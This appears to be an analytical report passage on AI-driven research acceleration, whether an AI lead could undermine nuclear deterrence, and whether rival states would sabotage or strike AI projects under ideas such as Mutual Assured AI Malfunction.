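Anthropic's research may have reached about that speed. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining the company from the inside. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help competitors. The redactions make the finding harder to check, but they also suggest that Anthropic's lead rests partly on knowledge its rivals do not yet have.

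METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away.

Anthropic's speed-up may have a less dramatic explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's progress may have doubled in speed in late 2025 because it was adopting the same kind of training later. Epoch AI likewise traced an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as others. If this explanation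 is right, Anthropic was a follower catching up by imitation, and λx could still be negative.

A second set of data comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, examined this loss for 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

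That does not mean that the models' capabilities were improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another pseudonymous post, offers a simpler explanation for the sudden fall. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, the research accumulated in that time took effect at once. A company can clear such a backlog only once, so the pace should slow again if gw is right. If AI research agents caused the fall, the pace should continue or increase.

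Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts suggest. At an 80 percent success rate, benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times as long as the tasks AI completed inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Forecasts based on these benchmarks may therefore place an intelligence explosion too early. But AI that can do only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time, so Naam's figures do not conflict with METR's finding.

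Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence for an earlier date for full automation of AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. For an explosion to happen, better AI must provide much more research labour, that labour must speed up research even if computing power stays fixed, and faster research must keep producing better AI. Davidson now considers the first condition much more likely to hold. The second is less certain because researchers still need chips to test ideas. A doubling of research speed rules out the strictest version of that bottleneck, but a chip shortage could still slow research later.

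Even an intelligence explosion need not lengthen the leader's lead in time if the follower could soon have one of its own. A Chinese laboratory four months behind has research agents about as good as the best American ones were four months ago. If agents double the speed of research in both countries, China could remain four months behind, but those four months would represent a larger gap in ability. The lead in months would also grow if the leader had many more chips to run its agents and their experiments, or if it kept its best agents for its own researchers. In the second case, comparisons of released models would not reveal the growing lead.

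## Could an AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output. Yet neither can safely invade it, because it could destroy some of their cities. If nuclear deterrence survives AI, a follower could fall a hundredfold behind, as in many of Sytsma's simulations, and still be dangerous to attack or to coerce over anything it considers vital. But if AI removes that deterrent, a lead could become close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and the follower might go from secure to defenceless in a few years or less.

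Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after an enemy's first strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat it in a March 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could destroy all of its rival's weapons in a "splendid first strike", cut the command links that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences that can stop whatever the rival launches.

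### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest claim in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), which is that a state with an AI lead of a couple of years, or perhaps only months, could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border to sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

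Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty or thirty years beat one of the world's largest armies. The ground war took 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 dead. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is poor evidence about deterrence. He also mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted 99 percent of some 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the other 1 percent would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

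*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would end deterrence and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. It might come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, or an impenetrable missile defence.

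In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach mainly because of their cost, which AI could cut tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to look for the wakes of submerged submarines, laser satellites that can detect submarines 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find. It could also put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might keep deaths in the tens of thousands and weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

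Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker can always outbuild the defender. If interceptors cost $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But that would require a hundredfold fall in their cost, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two weapons cost the same.

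Even a tenfold fall in costs may be hard to achieve. At the two American rocket companies Pimpale examined, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration for another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching the rockets by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects some of that saving, because the price of many components mostly covers research and testing. He also expects larger savings on military products than on commercial ones, because military products involve more paperwork.

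### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a shift in power can cause war, argues in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. He objects that assuming AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow makes sensible discussion of policy impossible, because someone can always imagine a capability that defeats any given defence. He therefore asks what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

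An AI could not foresee a choice made at random. If a commander decides how to attack by tossing coins in a private room, no amount of intelligence will reveal the plan before the order goes out. A missile that changes course at random is similarly hard for the defence to predict.

A disarming strike would also depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test together. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time, using sensors, missiles and people untried in such an attack. It would have no chance to learn from failed attempts, as air traffic operators can. Fearon does not see how AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

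The follower can make the job harder, often without advanced AI of its own:

- **Decoys:** It can build large numbers of dummy launchers and warheads.
- **Air-gapping:** It can cut its command systems off from outside networks and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. Cyberattacks on those systems would probably have only temporary effects, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.
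- **New hiding places:** Submarines could patrol in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of an enemy's navy.
- **Other means of delivery:** If missiles could no longer get through, the follower could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the leader's country or hide them on the seabed. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances.

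Fearon concedes that highly effective mind control would defeat these measures, but considers it fanciful. Some of the measures also have problems. A bomb hidden in a rival's city deters the rival only if it suspects the bomb is there, but then it would search for the bomb and might treat it as an act of war. A submarine in a lake is safe from enemy ships, but the attacker has a much smaller area to search than in the ocean.

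Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Even a state that is losing on the battlefield can raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength. Kim Jong Un, for example, plausibly cares more about staying in power than the United States cares about removing him. An AI lead would make a state better at fighting, but it would not make the state care more about its rival's territory.

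### How perfect must a first strike be?

Suppose the follower has 200 launchers, and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. The table gives the results for other levels of accuracy.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number of survivors |
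|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Less than one in a billion | 20 |
| 0.99 | 13% | 2 |
| 0.999 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 0.9995 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.9999 | 98% | 0.02 |

A leader that wanted a 90 percent chance of complete success would need a system that missed no more than about one launcher in 2,000. It would need roughly 6,000 tests without a miss to be 95 percent sure that the system was that good. It could test parts of the operation, for instance by tracking launchers in peacetime, but not the whole strike against a rival trying to survive.

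Small arsenals are much more vulnerable. If the leader had a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, it would have an 82 percent chance of destroying all the follower's launchers if there were 20, but only a 2 percent chance if there were 400. North Korea could therefore lose its protection long before Russia did, even though it is Fearon's main example of how much nuclear weapons protect a weak state.

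The assumption of independence matters a lot. AI that can recognise one launcher could probably recognise many others, and a decoy that fooled it once might fool it everywhere. In the extreme case, a single tracking system finds either every launcher or none. If it works 99 percent of the time, the leader has a 99 percent chance of complete success and a 1 percent chance of facing all 200 launchers.

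A failure that affects all the follower's launchers at once would also change the result. Suppose the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher and a 90 percent chance of using a cyberattack to cut the links that carry the order to fire. The follower can retaliate only if at least one launcher survives (87 percent) and the links still work (10 percent), so its chance of retaliating is about 9 percent. The cyberattack helps the leader about as much as raising its chance of destroying each launcher from 99 to 99.95 percent.

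Cutting a state's links to its nuclear forces might trigger retaliation instead of preventing it, because some states have prepared for the loss of those links. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system describe it as passing launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

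Missile defence could make up for some of a first strike's failures. If each launcher held one missile, and the leader had a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher and a 90 percent chance of intercepting each surviving missile, its chance of escaping retaliation would be 82 percent, compared with 13 percent without missile defence. Fearon mostly considers disarming strikes and missile defences separately, and so may underestimate what they could do together. But a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one such submarine survived the strike, a defence with a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 13 percent chance of stopping all 200.

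### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they cannot detect each other. AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites.

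*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for the noise a submarine makes, could improve detection, and that it would do so gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) points out that the same advances in sensing, autonomous vehicles and communication can also help protect submarines. Russia and China can use them in waters close to home.

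Some Chinese engineers are more optimistic about detection. In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study of an AI system for hunting submarines. The study concluded that it might soon be nearly impossible for submarines to survive, according to Chen in the South China Morning Post. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, doubt the claim that such a system would reduce a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. They say it would need several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the target's signature, Asia Times reports.

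The reassuring forecasts may assume that detection technology will advance at its normal speed. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times as fast, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, twenty years of progress would take two. A research breakthrough would threaten submarines sooner than Sanchez expects, but only after the leader had built the sensors and spread them across the oceans, including waters where a rival could sabotage them.

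Mobile launchers seem an easier target for AI. The United States has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train an AI system on. Winter-Levy notes that AI would only have to narrow down the launchers' possible locations, because the attacker could then bombard the whole area with nuclear weapons. But the follower could put nets over roads, build decoys or move its launchers at night and under cloud.

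Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that states cannot rely on more data and faster computers to solve this problem. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains his two main reasons. One is that some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. A computer needs a theory of which data to ignore, and it cannot safely get that theory from the same data.

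Geist's other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly a problem gets harder as it grows. Suppose two satellites photograph the same ten trucks at different times. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in one picture to those in the other, and with twenty trucks there are more than two billion billion. Computers have shortcuts for matching two pictures, but no known method for matching three or more is always both fast and exact. Sensor fusion, which combines data from many sources, raises problems of this kind. An extra sensor rules out some wrong answers but also adds to the calculation.

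As Lin explains, Geist's result applies only to the worst case, which a commander might never face. A computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with much less work. Nearly optimal answers are good enough for many military purposes, but a disarming strike based on one could leave some launchers intact. The follower would also try to make the attacker's problem as hard as possible. Still, computational complexity does not prove that AI could never find a particular set of 200 launchers. Winter-Levy is unsure he would go as far as Geist.

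*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by Geist and his RAND colleague Alvin Moon, examines the limits that computational complexity and physics place on AGI more generally. History also offers some support for Geist's view. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period is over, and mobile launchers can still hide. Geist thinks AI may help the hider more than the seeker, and Lin adds that a state can test decoys against its own forces, which it knows better than any attacker does.

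### Could the leader strike before the follower adapts?

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into military advantage faster than the follower adapts. If the leader does, the follower's nuclear forces will be vulnerable for a time. The follower would see a new missile defence system or thousands of underwater sensors being installed, and would have time to respond. But it might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing data the leader already collected.

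The best defence against an unseen breakthrough is to prepare before it happens. Nets and decoys are cheap and need no advanced technology, while new submarines can take many years to build. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons protect a state only temporarily, and that a state without comparable AI will not act fast enough to save its deterrent. This is plausible if each countermeasure must be followed by a more expensive one, but less so if a truckload of netting can defeat a constellation of satellites, as Lalwani and Winter-Levy suggest.

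The leading state also has to trust its AI enough to act. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons, and whether he would order a strike based on it. Leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, whereas the consequences of losing an AI race are much less certain. This would make most leaders cautious, but a government that had relied on AI in other matters for years might trust it more readily.

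The United States may already have had such a window from the 1960s to the 1980s, when its navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The United States did not attack, but it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a leading state would do if it could strike safely, as are the years of American nuclear monopoly.

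### What a partial advantage does in a crisis

Experts disagree about whether destroying most, but not all, of a rival's weapons would help the leader. According to the theory of mutually assured destruction, even 10 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States, so destroying the other 90 percent would make little difference. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also think a state that can limit its losses can make more credible threats.

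Fearon's auction offers a way to compare the two views. Suppose the leader values winning a dispute at 1 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. It will accept up to about a 1 percent risk of war. If AI reduces the leader's expected loss in a war to 20, it will accept about 5 percent. A follower that would lose 100 and values the same dispute at 10 will accept about 9 percent, so it still outbids the leader. If the follower values the dispute at only 2, it will accept about 2 percent and loses an auction it would have won before. If AI only partly erodes deterrence, it would therefore help the leader most in disputes that the follower cares about only moderately.

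A partial advantage also makes accidents more likely. A follower that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may plan to launch on warning, while the incoming missiles are still in flight. It may let junior officers fire if they lose contact with the capital, or drive its launchers faster. These measures strengthen deterrence, but they leave less time and fewer people to catch a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm a malfunction and did not pass it on as an attack.

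Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems when they are more confident in their ability to retaliate. A follower that fears losing this ability might therefore hand more of its warning and launch decisions to AI. People often overestimate new technologies and become less likely to catch their errors, so the follower could rely on AI most heavily when it is least reliable. This is a prediction from reasoning, as there is little evidence yet about how militaries will use modern AI in nuclear systems.

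These dangers can arise even if the leader has no working first-strike capability. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AI can do. If the follower thinks its deterrent is about to disappear, it may expand its arsenal, put its forces on higher alert or consider attacking first. Pimpale likewise expects states to react before the leader has built any of the weapons he describes. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike.

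The leader could also act on a mistaken belief. It might press the follower harder because it thought its missile defences worked, even though the follower still had enough weapons to retaliate and knew it. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the military pursuit of AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about AI's immediate effects. For the same reason, Lalwani advises officials to be careful about saying they must be first to develop some new "wonder weapon". Such talk could frighten a rival into a nuclear build-up even if no such weapon is possible.

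### Conventional and cyber power

Even if nuclear deterrence holds, an AI lead could help a state win limited conflicts. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects early users of AI to have similar opportunities to seize marginal territory, sometimes even from a nuclear power. A more serious case would be a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could help China disable American bases and ships in the western Pacific. The United States could protect its conventional missiles as it protects its nuclear ones, by moving and hiding them, but this would take time.

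If both sides have advanced AI, Fearon expects it to favour the defender on land. An attacker has to cross open ground, where better surveillance and more accurate weapons make it easier to hit. Weisiger similarly argues that even a perfect strategist could not find a way through a well-prepared defence without heavy losses. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended with the German army cut off. AI might have identified the best plan, but that plan would still have been risky. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jammers and nets. A military that relies on AI would also have to replace large numbers of machines, so its manufacturing capacity could limit how much it gained from better software.

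Cyberattacks could be more one-sided. AI that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them might disable a rival's communications and sensors just before a conventional attack. Fearon thinks this could greatly help an attacker in the short run if only one side has the capability. If both have it, neither can be sure that its own systems will work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war. So far, cyberattacks have done less damage than many people feared. Russia has had strong reasons to use its best cyberattacks against Ukraine, but its attacks have not disabled Ukrainian society.

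A nuclear-armed follower could answer a devastating cyberattack by threatening nuclear retaliation. That makes Hendrycks and colleagues' "subnuclear dominance" less useful against a nuclear state than the name implies, at least when vital interests are at stake. The follower would find it harder to make such a threat over many small attacks, especially if it could not prove who was responsible.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and for them an AI lead could be decisive much sooner. They could not raise the bidding in Fearon's auction, so nuclear deterrence would not offset the leader's conventional and cyber advantages unless a nuclear ally was willing to protect them. Weisiger expects the gap between militaries that use AI well and those that do not to keep growing. He thinks the leader would still have trouble governing a defeated country, and that people who suspected AI propaganda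 might resist more strongly. But these difficulties would come too late to save the defeated country's army and government. If even a small nuclear arsenal offers the protection Fearon describes, a rival's AI lead would give states without one a strong reason to build it.

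## Would a rival attack or sabotage to stop the leader?

States have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear weapons program before it produced a weapon. Those attacks are the closest precedent for a strike on another country's AI, since both use force against a technology that would make a rival stronger. In 2010 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published data on cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Governments that were not already at war with each other considered such attacks far more often than they carried them out.

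### The record against nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another state's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when the two had fought before, when their foreign policies were very different, and when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and now disagree about a great deal, so their rivalry looks dangerous on the first two counts. The third applies only to an American attack on China, since China is the autocratic state of the two.

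American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance very little, and that a strike might miss some facilities and would only buy time. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked, and China tested one a month later. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked them.

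In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had begun to operate. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was badly suited to making bomb material, and that the raid turned a half-hearted weapons effort into a determined secret one. That programme ended only with the Gulf War of 1991. Israel also bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria does not seem to have tried again.

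Iran has faced the longest campaign. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked roughly a thousand of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and over the following decade assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. Afterwards, international inspectors could not verify what had become of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. American forces fought Iran again in early 2026.

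Governments that held back usually doubted that an attack would work or feared a wider war. Hardly any of the states that were attacked could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Israel was an exception when Iraq fired missiles towards its reactor at Dimona in 1991, but Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition and had less to lose. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the record suggests that neither would lightly bomb the other. There is less reason to expect restraint with sabotage, which Iran's enemies used for years without starting a full-scale war.

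An AI programme would also be harder to destroy than a nuclear one. Centrifuges are bulky, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. Destroying a data centre would leave the leader short of computing capacity, but the leader could keep copies of the model elsewhere.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines when a state might start a preventive war over AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. In its framework, a government weighs how much it expects power to shift, how well force would work, what it would lose by using force, and whether it would end up in a conflict with its rival anyway.

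They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists what enthusiasts say AGI could provide: weapons nobody can defend against, defences that stop even a large nuclear attack, growth that transforms the balance of power, and the means to manipulate a rival's political system. A leader who believed all this would be far more frightened of a rival getting AGI first than one who expected it to add a percentage point to growth.

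Chinese leaders do not seem to accept all of this argument. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. CNAS likewise finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could, and put the technology to better use. In that case, an attack would damage the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

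The government must also expect its rival to misuse the new power, by going to war or making excessive demands. Britain did not consider bombing American nuclear plants in 1945, although the bomb left it far behind the United States. A follower whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike has less reason to fear invasion, but it might still expect the leader to press it on trade or disputed territory.

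An attack or sabotage would mostly delay the leader, and the value of that delay depends on how close the race is. Suppose China is four months behind the United States and sabotage sets the American program back three months. The United States would still be a month ahead, and would now have a grievance against China. If the sabotage set it back a year, China would move eight months ahead, and the United States would have the motive to attack that China had before.

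How much an attacker stands to lose depends on the method. Mueller's possible targets include laboratories, chip plants, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and the people who build or pay for them. The methods include missile strikes, cyberattacks, assassination and covert sabotage of a project's work. A missile strike on American soil could start a war between nuclear powers, but an attacker might lose almost nothing by planting a software fault that nobody can trace. As in the worked model of preventive war, a state is more tempted to attack when it has less to lose by doing so.

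Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One likely reason is that a state with AGI knows what it can do and may be able to use it in the attack, while a follower has to act on a forecast, against a state that is already ahead.

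Their findings create a problem for anyone who advises governments. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether it is better to teach policymakers how powerful AI could become or to leave them uninformed, since belief in a decisive advantage is what makes an attack attractive. Keeping them uninformed would probably not work for long, because AI companies have a strong incentive to advertise what they are building. A government might also first learn how powerful AI could become during a crisis, with no time to check whether it is true.

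*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the usual case for racing to superintelligence assumes that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, the rival has a strong reason to attack before it loses. An American official who accepts this case for racing should therefore expect China to be willing to fight to stop the United States from winning. The official could avoid this conclusion by arguing that China would not notice in time or could not do enough damage, which are the central disputes in the debate about sabotage.

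### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no great power can safely let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate to everyone else. By this reasoning, other states would disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that understood this would not attempt it.

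Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* describes how sabotage could escalate from espionage to covert interference that makes training runs fail, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical strikes on data centres. A state would try the quieter methods first, to limit the damage and to give its rival a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that MAIM already describes the great powers' situation, whether or not governments have announced it, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They propose that governments make the arrangement safer, for instance by telling each other what they would do at each step of escalation and by building data centres far from cities.

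Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument that a rival would attack into separate claims. The follower must feel threatened, notice the danger in time, be able to do enough damage, and prefer the risks of attacking to those of waiting. If each of these were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of an attack would be only 24 percent. That might still deter a leader that felt secure, but it might not deter one that thought its rival would otherwise gain the capability first.

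Some game theory supports the prediction that rivals would turn to sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic choices and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. But this result gives little support to deterrence, which works only if the threat of sabotage makes it unnecessary, because both sides in the model keep sabotaging each other.

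### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to MAIM within weeks of its publication in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, and Mazarr has since restated their objections. Suppose a government's spies detect nine in ten real breakthroughs but also raise a false alarm in one out of ten years without a breakthrough. If the chance of a breakthrough in a given year is 5 percent, only about a third of the alarms will be right. The rest could lead to attacks on projects that were not about to succeed.

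Large AI projects are visible to rivals because they employ thousands of people, buy chips from outside suppliers and use as much electricity as a city. But rivals most need to know how good the latest unreleased model is, and a company can limit that knowledge to far fewer people.

Even with perfect intelligence about the leader's progress, a rival would not know when to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come unevenly and through many small steps, so a system might transform software long before biology. Hendrycks and his co-authors are especially concerned about AI that improves AI with little human help, and a state could draw its red line there. But companies are approaching that line gradually. The share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete without help doubled between March and October 2026, and no government treated that as grounds for an attack. It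 is hard to say why a government would treat the next increase differently.

An attacker would then have to do enough damage. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MAIM does not require destroying everything, because the largest training runs depend on a few very big sites and may be vulnerable to sabotage without explosives. But partial success might not last. If the leader had spread its computing over twenty equal sites and lost half of them, experiments that used to take six months would take about a year. The leader would probably spend that year hiding and dispersing what remained.

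The threat of attack could also make the leader hurry. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that a state that reached superintelligence in time could use it to block the attack, which gives each side a reason to race. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a similar incentive to deploy an unfinished and unsafe AGI before a rival can deploy its own. The article assumes that the winner takes everything. The nuclear evidence gives good reason to doubt that, but a government that believed it might still deploy early.

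MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but Mazarr thinks it reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by acting first, whereas under MAIM each side promises to act first. A government watching for the right moment to act would study every hint of progress with near paranoia, and the three RAND researchers fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

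Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later published a reply to the critics. The most persuasive defence of MAIM is that a frightened follower might resort to sabotage even without a doctrine calling for it. If so, governments would do better to agree on limits beforehand than to improvise them in a crisis. Early nuclear deterrence was also full of ambiguity, and a threat might deter even a leader that was unsure its rival would carry it out.

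This defence is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Hendrycks and his co-authors make. Both countries can certainly spy on and disrupt some of each other's AI work. But MAIM describes the world only if fear of sabotage is also holding them back, and both are investing very rapidly. Mazarr sees no sign that either government thinks in MAIM's terms. MAIM is a more plausible account of what a desperate follower might do than of what restrains the leader today.

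### Data centres in China and chip plants in Taiwan

The United States might also want to attack if China developed AGI first. CNAS's report on AGI considers what Washington should do in that case, and its summary recommends rehearsing the decision to work out when and how the government might step in against a Chinese AGI programme. According to a South China Morning Post article quoted in Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!*, the report's author, Jacob Stokes, told an online event that the United States should prepare for scenarios that might call for extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. He reportedly also said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

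CNAS recommends preparing for such a decision, which is different from recommending a strike. It also recommends opening diplomatic channels with China on AI. Stokes has reportedly acknowledged that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have not crossed. Asking beforehand what evidence would justify an attack might even make a hasty one less likely. But Chinese officials who read the headlines may not make these distinctions, and they now have a reason to hide and harden their data centres.

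China could hurt the American AI industry without attacking American territory, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, including those in American data centres. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply, and fighting could destroy the factories. This would slow American progress if it depended on building more data centres every year. It would do much less to stop a leader a few months from a breakthrough, because the chips already installed would keep working.

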